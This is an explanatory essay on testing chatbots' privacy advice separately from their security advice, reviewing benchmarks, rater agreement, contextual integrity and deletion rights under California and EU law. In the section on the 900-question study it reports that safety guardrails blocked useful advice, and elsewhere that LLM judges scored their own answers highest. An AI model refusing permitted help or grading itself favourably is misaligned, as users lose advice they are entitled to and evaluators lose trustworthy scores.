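# Evaluating Privacy Advice from Large Language Models Separately from Security Advice

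## Early tests of chatbot security advice and the privacy questions they left out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce text, and a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a product that runs on one. People ask chatbots how to protect themselves online. Some of their questions are about security, which means keeping accounts, devices or data from people who have no authority to use them. For example, they ask whether an email is a scam or what to do after someone breaks into an account. Other questions are about privacy, which concerns what other parties collect, infer, share or keep about a person. Those parties often have a right to do so. An employer may log the sites that staff visit on a work laptop, and a shop may keep a customer's purchase history for years.

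Researchers tend to treat security and privacy as a single field, and most of their tests of chatbot advice either combine the two or cover only security. These tests can miss privacy errors because a test finds only the kinds of error that its designers thought to look for. For example, a chatbot might assure someone that private browsing hides everything from an employer. A person who believes this may reveal a health problem or a job search without losing a password or catching a virus.

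### What counts as good advice

Researchers studied the quality of security advice well before chatbots gave any. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, evaluated the advice people would find by searching. They collected search queries from 50 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), took the top twenty Google results for each query, and added pages that security specialists and librarians recommended. This produced 1,264 documents, from which two researchers extracted 374 distinct recommended behaviours, such as using a password manager or covering a laptop's camera.

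They graded this material on comprehensibility, actionability and efficacy. They measured comprehensibility with a Cloze test, in which readers fill gaps in a passage; a score above 50% indicates that readers at least partly understood it. For actionability, ordinary users said how confident they would be about following a piece of advice, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be. For efficacy, professional security experts judged whether a typical user would end up better off, no different or worse off, and how high a priority the advice deserved. A total of 1,586 users and 41 experts took part, with three users and three experts assessing each behaviour.

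The experts considered 89% of the behaviours effective, but they also placed 118 of them among the five most important things a user should do. Redmiles and colleagues concluded that the problem was the volume of advice and how it was prioritised. A chatbot's answer can likewise be entirely true and still leave the user not knowing where to start.

Privacy advice was, in their words, "more of a mixed bag". Users found a quarter of it unactionable and much of the rest quite easy to follow. None of it was among the experts' top three practices. That last result calls for caution, though, because after correction for multiple comparisons, priority ratings for privacy advice differed significantly from those for only one of the eleven other topics, passwords.

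Redmiles and colleagues also measured efficacy in terms of security. According to their slides, they asked the experts whether following the advice would "make users more secure". The experts qualified through hacking contests, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), security-related programming or security certificates, although some worked on privacy for advocacy organisations. A few of their estimates look odd as judgements about privacy. Their median estimate was that using a browser's incognito mode reduces a user's risk by 45%, against 15% for limiting the personal information that others collect online. Incognito mode mainly stops the browser from keeping a record on the device, and does not hide traffic from an employer who runs the network. Only three experts assessed each behaviour, so neither number deserves much weight, but a 45% reduction in privacy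 risk is also hard to interpret without knowing whom the user wants to keep out.

### Whether the graders agree

These studies rely on human judgement, so readers need to know whether different judges would have reached the same verdicts. The obvious measure, how often two raters agree, can mislead when nearly all answers are correct, because two people who tick "correct" without reading will agree nearly all the time.

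Researchers therefore correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The usual statistic is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of answers, and would have agreed on 50% by assigning verdicts at random in their usual proportions, then kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means they did no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means they agreed on every answer. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more.

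The correction for chance agreement can be large. When two of the researchers in the web-advice study sorted the same 165 documents by topic, they agreed 96% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was only 0.69. By the formula, chance agreement must have been around 88%, presumably because most topics are absent from most documents, so two people would often agree by chance that a topic was absent.

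A high kappa also doesn't mean the raters are right. All three experts who saw the advice to change passwords only if they have been compromised called it harmful, though the US standards agency NIST had by then adopted much the same guidance. Any test based on expert opinion has this problem, and it matters particularly for privacy because laws and company policies can change between when a test is written and when it is used.

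### Testing chatbots on false beliefs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that researchers use to compare models. Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, built an early benchmark from public misconceptions. They gathered some 400 academic papers on how people understand security and privacy, extracted about 500 misconceptions and kept 122 after removing duplicates. These include the beliefs that any website using HTTPS, an encrypted connection, is trustworthy and that employers cannot track staff who use private browsing mode.

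In March 2023, the researchers put every statement to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Each prompt presented the statement as something the user had heard and asked whether it was true. Two of the researchers labelled the answers by stance, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80. All the statements are false, so rejecting one counted as correct and supporting one as an error. Partial support and refusals to take a position fell in between.

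Chen and colleagues tried each of the 122 statements once, then four more times in the same words, and then in four paraphrases. The table shows the share of statements they counted as correct or as errors; the rest fell in between.

| How they asked | ChatGPT correct | ChatGPT errors | Bard correct | Bard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 70.5% | 16.4% | 72.1% | 26.2% |
| Five times, same words | 58.2% | 27.0% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
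| Original plus four paraphrases | 45.9% | 33.6% | 47.5% | 39.3% |

The error rate in the table's top row isn't directly comparable with those below it, because the counting rule changes after that row. With five answers per statement, a single supporting answer made the whole statement an error, and all five had to reject it for the statement to count as correct. Under that rule, more tries would raise the error rate even if the chatbot got no worse. If each ChatGPT answer had carried an independent 16.4% chance of being wrong, about 59% of the statements would have drawn at least one error in five tries, but only 27% did. The errors must therefore have been concentrated on the same statements, so a user who asks again to check an answer will often get the same wrong one.

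The two lower rows use the same counting rule, so they can be compared more directly. Changing the wording added 6.6 percentage points to ChatGPT's error rate and 9 to Bard's. People don't phrase their worries like academic papers, so the reworded condition is probably more realistic.

Chen and colleagues sorted their statements into six topics rather than into privacy and security. Some topics mix the two, but three are fairly easy to place. "Law and regulation" (14 statements) is largely about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. "Privacy and anonymity tools" (25) includes private browsing and VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another computer. "Malware and device security" (21) is plainly about security. On a single try, ChatGPT wrongly supported 42.9% of the legal statements and 4.8% of the malware ones. Bard did worst on privacy tools, at 32%.

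That looks like a large gap in the direction one would expect if privacy were harder, but the percentages represent only six of 14 privacy statements and one of 21 malware statements. ChatGPT also took no position on another four malware statements, which didn't count as errors but didn't help the user either. Over five tries, the gap shrank to seven of 14 against five of 21. I would call the результат suggestive, and no more than that if a bigger set failed to show the same pattern.

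The pattern is suggestive, but a handful of differently chosen statements could have erased it.

One of the legal statements is the false claim that consent under the GDPR must be "explicit" whenever a company relies on consent to process personal data. The law's general standard is "unambiguous" consent, which has a different legal meaning, and the chatbots confused the two. An answer with this mistake reads well to anyone who does not know data protection law, and knowing how computers work would not help a rater spot it.

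A chatbot that rejected every statement would get full marks on a test made only of false ones. The stance labels also hide mixed answers. About 3% of ChatGPT's answers over the repeated tries opened by agreeing with the statement and then contradicted it. Chen and colleagues reasonably labelled these as correct, but a user who read only the opening words would have come away with the wrong idea. Rejecting a false belief is also only part of advising someone, since a person who learns that private mode will not hide them from an employer still has to decide what to do instead.

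### Rubrics and LLM judges

Researchers now often grade answers to open questions with a rubric, a list of what the answer to a particular question should and should not contain, with points for each item. For example, suppose the question is whether an employer can see the sites someone visits in private mode on a work laptop. A rubric might give five points for explaining that the employer can still monitor the network or the device, two for explaining that private mode clears the local history, and three for avoiding the false claim that private mode encrypts the connection. An answer that warns about the employer, omits the local history and makes no false claim would score eight out of ten. The score reflects omissions as well as errors, and a reader can see how the points were awarded.

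Applying rubrics by hand takes a lot of expert time, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the answer and the rubric and returns a verdict on each criterion. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) scored 40,500 answers this way, after finding a correlation of 0.85 between its judge's scores and those of experts. Judges have biases, however. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two of the three models used as judges gave their highest average scores to their own answers. A judge is also limited by its rubric, so an answer that is wrong about who else can see the data loses no points if no criterion covers this.

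### Nine hundred security questions

Vijay Prakash, Kevin Lee and colleagues graded chatbot answers by hand on a much larger scale than Chen and colleagues. Their study, *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, appears in NYU's *AI advice in the real world* as a paper from ACSAC 2025, a computer security conference. They wanted to go beyond known misconceptions to the ordinary questions users have, so they collected 900 questions on seven areas of security and online safety from published lists of frequently asked questions. They put these questions to versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemini.

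They graded the answers on four criteria, including accuracy and thoroughness. Fleiss's kappa for accuracy was 0.73, meaning the raters' agreement was nearly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. GPT's answers were fully accurate on 73% of the questions and thorough on 68%. The share that were both could be anywhere from 41% to 68%, depending on how much the faults overlapped. Across the criteria, the raters found 415 answers perfect.

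The models had broad general knowledge of the subject, but their failures followed patterns. Some answers were wrong, and others repeated advice that was once standard but is now outdated. Guidance on passwords has been revised, for example, but models can still learn from years of web pages that recommend changing them regularly. Other answers talked around the question or did not address it. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the study, the models also often failed to mention relevant research, and safety guardrails, the restrictions meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, got in the way of useful advice.

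All of these failings could also affect privacy advice. An outdated description of an app's privacy settings, for example, would mislead a user in the same way. But Prakash and colleagues had 900 questions to grade by hand and had to limit the study's scope, so they left privacy questions for future work. Later descriptions of the study obscure this exclusion. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who call it the closest work to their own, describe its questions as being about privacy, safety and security, and Kim and colleagues also classify it as work on security and privacy. Someone who relied on those summaries could easily think that experts had already checked how well chatbots answer privacy questions on this scale.

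All of these scores are now out of date. Bard no longer exists under that name, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. By June 2026, Kim and colleagues were reporting "good enough" answers from GPT 5.5 on 98% of their prompts, while Meiklejohn and colleagues found an average score of 82% across 18 models, with one answer in ten below 65%. These tests used different questions and scoring, so their results cannot be read as a trend, but they do show that the error rates from 2023 should not be used to describe current chatbots. The older studies remain useful for their methods and their choice of what to measure.

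### The argument for a separate assessment

That choice of what to measure gives rise to an argument:

1. Answers to privacy questions are right or wrong on different grounds from answers to security questions.
2. Tests of security advice do not check those grounds.
3. So privacy advice needs an assessment of its own.

Examples like the work laptop suggest that privacy advice should be judged on different grounds from security advice. A security expert can determine whether private mode hides browsing from an employer. But the country's law, the company's policy and perhaps the employment contract determine whether the employer may keep the logs, for how long, and whether it may show them to a manager. How much this should bother the user depends partly on the user.

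Good security advice also depends on circumstances. According to the NYU page, which draws on research into security and technology-facilitated abuse, an AI system should check whether a statement is true "here, for this user". A person whose violent partner knows their passwords needs different advice from a person worried about strangers. Dependence on context therefore cannot distinguish privacy advice from security advice. Any real difference must lie in something more specific, such as the legal position of a party who already holds the data lawfully.

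The claim that security tests miss these grounds is true of Prakash and colleagues' test by design, and largely true of the expert ratings of web advice, which measured security. It is less true of Chen and colleagues' test, because nearly a third of the statements concern law or privacy tools, and the one about explicit consent tests the relevant kind of legal knowledge. A combined test can therefore include privacy questions and score them on suitable grounds if its designers write criteria for them.

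"An assessment of its own" could mean a separate benchmark, or only separate questions, rubrics and scores within a shared one, which would take less work. The argument supports the second option just as well. It would also have much less practical force if models that do well on security turned out to do equally well on privacy, because a security score could then stand in for both. Matching average scores would be evidence of this only if the privacy rubrics included criteria for privacy errors. Without those criteria, an answer that wrongly tells someone their employer cannot see the logs could score as well as a correct one.

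## How privacy questions differ from security questions

Anyone who writes criteria for privacy errors must first be able to recognise a privacy question. The main clue is that it still makes sense when everyone involved is acting within their rights. A security question usually doesn't, because it is about keeping out people who have no such rights. Some problems involve both, such as a thief copying someone's medical records.

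### Where the two kinds of risk come from

NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* separates the two fields by the source of the harm. Cybersecurity programmes protect information and systems from unauthorised activity to preserve confidentiality (only authorised people can see the data), integrity (nobody has improperly altered it) and availability (users can access it when they need it). Privacy programmes manage the risks that data processing creates for individuals.

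NIST's draft *Privacy Framework 1.1* (2025), a voluntary guide for organisations, uses "processing" for everything an organisation does with data from collection to disposal, including logging, retention, use and sharing. Processing can cause problems ranging from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, economic loss and physical harm.

NIST's example is the smart electricity meter, which records household electricity use in such detail that the readings can show how people behave inside their homes. Some communities objected to the meters, although they were working as intended and nobody had broken into anything. *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports a similar dispute, in which General Motors agreed in October 2026 to a $220 million settlement with 36 attorneys general over its own collection and sharing of drivers' data.

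Privacy and security risks overlap when a security failure exposes personal data, such as when an outsider steals customer records or an employee looks up a neighbour's file without permission. Some security failures don't involve personal data, since criminals can shut down a factory's machines without accessing information about anyone.

Only one of the framework's five groups of activities, Protect-P, deals with the overlap between privacy and security. The other four cover work such as finding out what data the organisation holds, setting policy, giving people control over their data and telling them what happens to it.

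NIST has not finished revising its Privacy Framework. It published version 1.0 in January 2020 and a draft of version 1.1 in April 2025, with the final version planned for that year. In January 2026, NIST said the final version would come later in the year (NIST, 2026), but it was still a draft on 5 November, according to *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*, a page from a compliance software vendor (Centraleyes, 2026). The delay matters little here because *NIST Privacy Framework*, an overview of version 1.0, already explained that privacy risks can arise without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability (Lefkovitz and Boeckl, 2020).

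A bigger limitation is that NIST wrote its guidance for organisations, while the people who ask chatbots for advice are those organisations' customers. This hardly matters for security, since a bank and its customer both want to keep thieves out. But their interests can diverge on privacy, because the organisation may profit from the processing that worries the customer. The customer also can't redesign the meter, but can ask what it records, who receives the readings and whether they can refuse it. Useful advice has to address those questions.

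### Contextual integrity

People who know that privacy risk comes from data processing still have to decide which processing to object to. NIST advises organisations to look for problems even where they comply fully with the law, but it acknowledges that ethical decisions have no objective standard and rest on a society's norms, values and legal expectations. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is an attempt to describe those norms precisely enough to use them.

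In this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, rejects the ideas that privacy means secrecy and that all data collection violates it. Patients tell doctors about their symptoms, and tenants show landlords their finances. These flows respect privacy if they fit the norms of their context, such as healthcare or renting a home.

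To compare a flow with a norm, one has to specify five parameters. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of someone who applies for a mortgage and signs a waiver so that the bank can get their credit report:

- **Subject**, the person the information is about: the applicant.
- **Sender**: Equifax, a credit bureau.
- **Recipient**: the bank.
- **Type of information**: the contents of a credit report.
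- **Transmission principle**, the condition under which the information flows: with the applicant's signed waiver.

If Equifax sends the bank the same report without a signed waiver from the applicant, the flow breaches the norm that the waiver would have satisfied. The other four parameters are unchanged, and the bank learns the same facts. Sending the report to the applicant's employer instead would also be a breach, because the applicant agreed only to let the bank see it.

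Consent is only one transmission principle. Information can also flow in confidence, by legal requirement, for money or reciprocally. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to rebut the common argument that video cameras in public places are acceptable because any passer-by could see the same people. People can see a passer-by who looks at them, but they can't see who is watching them through a camera.

*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out a procedure for evaluating an information flow. If the flow conforms to the relevant norm, the analysis stops. If it departs from the norm, or no norm covers it, the evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context itself. For instance, a doctor who reports an infectious disease to public health officials may go against the patient's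 wishes, but the report can still serve the purposes of healthcare.

The five parameters are useful for testing advice because people leave them out when they ask questions. Nissenbaum cites two large studies, conducted with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of data practices. All five parameters affected their judgments, and the results supported the view that a description is ambiguous when some are missing. "Can my clinic share my records?" omits the recipient and the condition. The answer may well be yes for a specialist treating the patient and no for an advertiser, so a chatbot that just answers "yes" has guessed the missing details.

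Contextual integrity is weaker at determining which norms deserve respect. It starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, and Nissenbaum concedes that critics may see these as the preferences of the powerful. The outcome can also depend on which context is chosen. A company that sells data from a health app might compare itself to a shop with a loyalty card, while its users might compare it to a clinic. The theory shows where they disagree, but someone still has to argue for one of the comparisons.

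Daniel Solove, a law professor, instead catalogues the problems that people call privacy problems. *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) argues that they have no common core, only family resemblances, and sorts them into 16 types under collection, processing, dissemination and invasion. "Aggregation", for example, means combining pieces of data to reveal something new about a person, and "exclusion" means not letting people know about or take part in the handling of their data. "Insecurity", or carelessness in protecting stored data, is just one of the 16. Another is "secondary use", which means using data for a new purpose without consent, and which the five parameters can miss. An employer might collect browsing logs to catch malware and later use them to judge productivity, without the data ever leaving the company. By 2019, Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded that the theory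 might need a sixth parameter, for use. The catalogue's boundary is loose, and María Angel and Ryan Calo, whose criticism Solove was answering, object that it offers no principled way to decide what counts as a privacy problem. In an audit, I think the list works best for checking whether any problems were missed.

### Sorting the hard cases

Topics are difficult to sort into privacy and security because most of them raise both kinds of question, so it is easier to sort the individual questions.

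| Case | A security question | A privacy question |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen laptop | Can the thief open my files? | Whose details were on it, and do I have to tell them? |
| Period-tracking app that lawfully sells data | Could someone break into my account? | Who buys the data, and can I have it deleted? |
| VPN | Can others on the café's network read my traffic? | What does the VPN company record about me? |
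| Location shared with a partner | Could a stranger get my location through my account? | What can my partner work out from it? |
| Stalkerware | How do I get this off my phone? | What has the person who installed it already learned? |
| Password manager | Is it safer than reusing one password? | Does the company know which sites I use? |

The laptop and the password manager are more about security than privacy. The thief has no authority to use the laptop, and if the disk is strongly encrypted and the thief lacks the key, the privacy problem may largely disappear too. People use a password manager mainly to keep intruders out. What its maker learns about them also matters, but usually less.

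The company behind the period-tracking app, by contrast, might have excellent security and sell the data anyway. The sale may be lawful, and a chatbot that replies "this is legal, and you agreed to the terms" could be correct on both points. But Nissenbaum observes that many of the practices that anger people most are lawful, and the user may have asked because they want to stop the sale or find another app. They need to know who receives the data, what recipients might infer from it, and what choices remain.

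A VPN changes who can observe someone's traffic. It can hide the contents and destinations from a café's network or the user's internet provider, but the VPN company can then see at least some of what the provider used to see. That may be fine for a user who is only worried about the café. But a user who wants nobody to have a record of their browsing has mostly replaced one company that could keep that record with another, and an answer that says a VPN makes them "private" or "anonymous" omits this.

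Location sharing between partners involves no intruder, since each person has chosen to let the other see where they are. After a separation, the norm can change even if the phone keeps sending coordinates to the same person under the same settings. A check for unauthorised access would find nothing wrong, but under contextual integrity the recipient has changed from a partner to a former partner, because the framework identifies people by their roles.

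Stalkerware, software that someone secretly installs to watch another person through their phone, is the hardest case to classify because "authority" can mean either technical access or the right to use it. A partner who knows the passcode can pass every check the phone makes, and may even own the phone and pay the bill. Most people would say the partner still has no right to use the phone this way, and in that sense stalkerware is a security problem as well as a privacy one. It is a privacy problem under either meaning, because someone is secretly collecting information about another person. In both cases, advice has to go beyond removing the software, because the person who installed it may notice that it has stopped reporting.

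### When good security advice is poor privacy advice

Suppose an employer requires staff to install its management software on their own phones before they can read work email, and an employee asks a chatbot whether the software is safe. The chatbot replies that the software is a standard precaution that can require a screen lock, keep the phone's encryption on, block malicious apps and erase the phone if it is stolen. This may all be true, and a security expert could reasonably give the answer full marks.

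But the same software might let the employer see which apps are on the phone, log the sites the employee visits or record where they are. An employer who can erase a stolen phone might also be able to erase the employee's photographs if they resign. All of this depends on the product, the employer's settings and local law, so the chatbot can't just say that the employer is spying. It could explain that these functions may exist, suggest asking for the employer's written policy, and mention a separate work phone or a work profile that keeps the employer's apps apart from personal ones. Without that information, the employee learns that the software protects the phone from strangers, but not what it reveals to the employer.

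Privacy advice can also weaken security. Someone who wants their laptop to stop sending data to its manufacturer might receive instructions to block all contact with the manufacturer's servers. That would reduce data collection, but it could also stop security updates, leaving the laptop vulnerable to attackers. A privacy rubric that ignored this risk would reward dangerous advice.

Privacy aims can also conflict with one another. NIST gives the example of an organisation that encrypts or distributes data so thoroughly that it cannot read the data itself. This limits what the organisation can observe, but it may also leave it unable to provide a copy when someone asks for their data. "Use the service with the strongest encryption" is therefore incomplete advice for someone who wants to find out what a company holds about them.

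### Separate scores for the same questions

These examples also support an objection to separating privacy from security. Someone who asks "is this app safe?" may be thinking of viruses, advertisers and a jealous partner at the same time. Researchers often study the two subjects together, and both HelpBench and Kim and colleagues' study of real prompts combine privacy and security questions. Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told ClearanceJobs that privacy and security are two perspectives on "fundamentally the same technical space".

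Solove writes that data security split off from privacy in the early 2000s, and that the split often hindered the protection of personal data. He traces serious breaches to organisations that kept the two apart, and thinks people protect data better when they treat the two as related. If he is right, testing privacy advice without considering security could repeat the mistake.

I think this is a good argument against asking separate questions but a much weaker one against giving separate scores. Graders can put the employee's question about the phone to a chatbot exactly as the employee would ask it, then score the answer twice, once for how well it deals with intruders and once for how well it deals with the employer. They don't have to decide whether the question is "really" about privacy. The laptop answer would score well on data collection and badly on updates, and a reader would see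 both results. Solove is concerned about people who look at only one side of a problem, and graders who score the same answer twice have to look at both.

A combined score can hide a gap between a model's security advice and its privacy advice. Suppose 80% of a test's points are for security and 20% for privacy. A model that earns 95% of the security points and half of the privacy points scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50, or 86%. A model that earns 86% of each gets the same total, though it would be a much better adviser for the employee. Publishing the two scores separately takes almost no extra work once the graders have marked both parts.

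However, separate scores can't make up for a shortage of suitable questions. If most of a test's questions are about phishing and malware, its privacy score will depend on so few criteria that one or two answers could change it noticeably. Chen and colleagues' 14 legal statements had this problem. A test would still need enough questions like the ones about the phone and the period-tracking app, where the party the user is worried about already has permission.

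## What makes a privacy answer correct

To score a privacy answer, graders need to know what would make it correct, and this can differ from one sentence to the next. If someone asks whether to keep using a free period-tracking app, a useful reply might cover what the phone lets the app collect, which companies receive the data, whether the user can have it deleted, and whether the app is worth keeping. These are questions of technology, company practice, law and the user's own priorities, respectively.

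### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example question | What graders can check it against | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fact | Does private browsing hide sites from my employer? | Experiments and technical documentation | New versions of the software |
| Company practice | Who gets my data from this app? | Privacy policies, recorded network traffic, disclosures to regulators | A new policy, owner or contract |
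| Law | Can I make this company delete my data? | Statutes, court rulings, regulators' guidance | New laws and rulings, or a move to another state or country |
| Judgment | Is this app worth what it learns about me? | The user's own priorities | A change in the user's life |

Technical facts are the easiest to check, because anyone with the right equipment can test them. A grader can check whether private browsing hides sites from an employer by visiting a site in private mode on a network they control and looking for it in the network's log. The answer should hold for years, since it follows from how browsers connect to websites. Directions for changing a phone's settings are technical too, but a software update can make them wrong.

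Evidence about company practice is usually incomplete. A privacy policy describes what a company may do, often in broad terms. A recording of an app's network traffic shows what data leaves the phone but not what happens to it afterwards, so even if an app sends data only to its maker, the maker could be selling it. Regulators can sometimes require companies to disclose more. California makes data brokers disclose whether they have shared data with foreign actors, law enforcement or developers of generative AI, according to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, a page from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. Evidence about what data a chatbot's own maker keeps has the same gaps. Graders can often establish only what a company had disclosed by a certain date, and an answer that states more than that as fact should lose points even if nobody can prove it false.

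Law has the most authoritative sources, and lawmakers often announce in advance when a change in the law will make an answer outdated. But a legal answer is correct only for a particular place, and statutes leave room for interpretation.

A judgment about privacy has no single correct answer, but graders can still find faults in it. For example, advice to keep an app might rely on a mistake about who receives the data, or ignore the user's remark that a former partner works for the company. Two answers could recommend opposite choices and both deserve full marks if each gets the facts right and explains what the user would gain and lose.

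### One question in three places

The correct answer to "How do I get data brokers to delete my information?" can depend heavily on where the person asking lives. Most people could not name a data broker, which California law defines as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship.

California residents can reach every registered data broker with one free request through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which CalPrivacy runs. DROP opened to consumers on 1 January 2026 (Jaworski, *Is your business a data broker?*). It covers over 650 brokers, and over 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

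Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least once every 45 days and process the requests there. They must report what they did with each request within 45 days of receiving it. The two periods add up to the 90 days that CalPrivacy tells residents to allow. A broker that fails to delete data as required risks a fine of $200 a day for each request, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*.

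An answer that stopped there would still mislead people, because brokers don't have to delete everything. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, lists exceptions that include public government records and data covered by other laws, such as some financial and health information. A broker that can't find an exact match may also keep the record for now but can no longer sell it. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* calls this outcome "opted out of sale", which a resident could easily mistake for deletion.

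Residents can improve their chances of a match by entering optional details, such as their phone's advertising ID or their car's identification number. Whether to give the state more data in order to have more deleted is a judgment that depends partly on how well DROP protects those details. DROP hashes them, turning them into scrambled codes that brokers compare with codes made from their own records. CalPrivacy tells users that nobody in the state government can then access their data. But hashing alone generally gives a phone number fairly weak protection, because someone who knows the method can hash every possible number and look for a match. A careful answer would describe hashing as a safeguard without promising that it can't be reversed.

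Early results look good but are hard to interpret. CalPrivacy reports that at least one broker deleted data for 99% of users, and that 100 or more brokers did so for 70%. It says these results cover the first three months, but it published them on 6 October, about nine weeks after processing began. A hundred brokers is less than a sixth of the total, and the figures don't include how many of the others had nothing to delete.

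California law also provides an example of a correct chatbot answer that will become wrong on a known date. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers many businesses besides brokers, a company does not have to delete information that it obtained from a third party. If a shop has bought an estimate of a customer's income, it can keep the estimate even after the customer asks it to delete their data. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a law, signed on 27 September, that removes this exception from 1 January 2027.

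**An EU country.** A resident of Ireland or Spain can't use DROP, and has to approach each broker under Article 17 of the GDPR. The article, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges an organisation to erase someone's data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, stresses that this is "not an absolute right". EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds:

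- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- The person withdraws their consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to the use of their data, or objects to direct marketing.
- The organisation has used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires it to erase the data.
- It collected the data by consent when offering an online service to a child.

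Even then, the organisation can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims.

With a data broker, an objection to direct marketing is often the simplest ground for erasure. Other objections fail if the company has overriding legitimate reasons to continue. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the two kinds of objection separately in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, so it has seven grounds instead of six. Both lists are correct, and a rubric that gave a point for the number of grounds would penalise good answers.

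The broker must reply within a month. If it erases the data, it must also tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must name those recipients if the person asks, which gives people a way to trace brokers they have never heard of.

Companies don't always do what Article 17 requires. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB rated overall compliance as "average". Some organisations used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data, and others had trouble removing data from back-ups. The authorities chose whom to contact in different ways, so the sample is not representative, and it provides little information about data brokers. Still, the findings show why the claim that a company must delete your data needs a separate check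 from the claim that it will.

EU law may change too. In February 2026, several cases about the right to erasure were pending before the EU's Court of Justice. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules. This was a step towards negotiations between the EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so a chatbot that presented the proposals as law at that point would have been wrong.

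Residents of **a US state without a general privacy law** usually have no general right to make a broker delete their data. Jaworski counts four states with laws regulating data brokers, of which only California has a single system for deletion. People elsewhere generally have to find each broker's opt-out form themselves, which can be difficult. Jackson (2026) mentions in *California's Privacy Delete Button* that reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep the pages out of Google's search results.

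For residents who have no legal right to deletion, the answer depends mainly on company practice. A broker may honour a deletion request because its own policy promises to, and an opt-out may stop it from selling a record without erasing the record. It would be bad advice to tell these residents that they can do nothing, so an answer should mention these options without claiming a right to deletion.

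The question as people would type it doesn't include enough information to tell which of these answers is correct. A chatbot could ask where the user lives or briefly explain how the answer varies, but if it sends everyone to DROP, its instructions won't work for most of the world.

Graders can make this kind of mistake too. The blog Byte Back says other states' privacy laws require companies to delete only "first-party" data, meaning data they collected from the consumer. But CalPrivacy names Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey as states where the right to deletion already covers data from other sources. A grader who used the blog as an answer key could mark down a correct answer for someone in Maryland. An answer key for legal claims therefore needs to record the place and date, and preferably the statute itself.

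### How much people disagree about privacy

Unlike these legal answers, judgments about privacy depend on how people feel about data brokers. A common argument for treating privacy separately is that people disagree about it unusually strongly. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) provides some evidence about the disagreement, but not about whether it is unusual.

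In one study, 677 people from 45 countries each rated 20 texts from 1 ("harmless") to 5 ("extremely private"). The texts came from a set of 250, drawn from ten collections that included medical questions, Reddit confessions, company emails and restaurant reviews. Thirteen language models rated all 250 on the same scale.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

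alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is roughly what would result from shuffling all the ratings among the texts. Alpha is interpreted like kappa, but it also works when each rater has rated only some of the texts.

Among the 677 people, alpha was 0.39, so they disagreed 61% as much as they would have by chance. When the researchers calculated alpha for each pair and averaged the results, they got 0.54. The second figure deserves less weight, because each person saw only 20 of the 250 texts, and two people had on average fewer than two texts in common.

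The raters' comments suggest that they weren't all answering the same question. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Another treated mental health as more private than reviews because of the topic. These two raters would give an anonymous post about depression very different scores, even if they agreed about who should be allowed to read it. The scale contributed to the confusion because its description of a 5 included both highly sensitive information and direct identifiers.

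The raters also had to judge how private a text was without knowing the recipient or the transmission principle, two of contextual integrity's five parameters. They might disagree less if they knew both.

The models agreed with each other (alpha of 0.58) somewhat more than the people did. They matched the average human rating closely, but agreed with individual people only about as well as people agreed with each other. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models can represent a general view of privacy but not the range of individual views.

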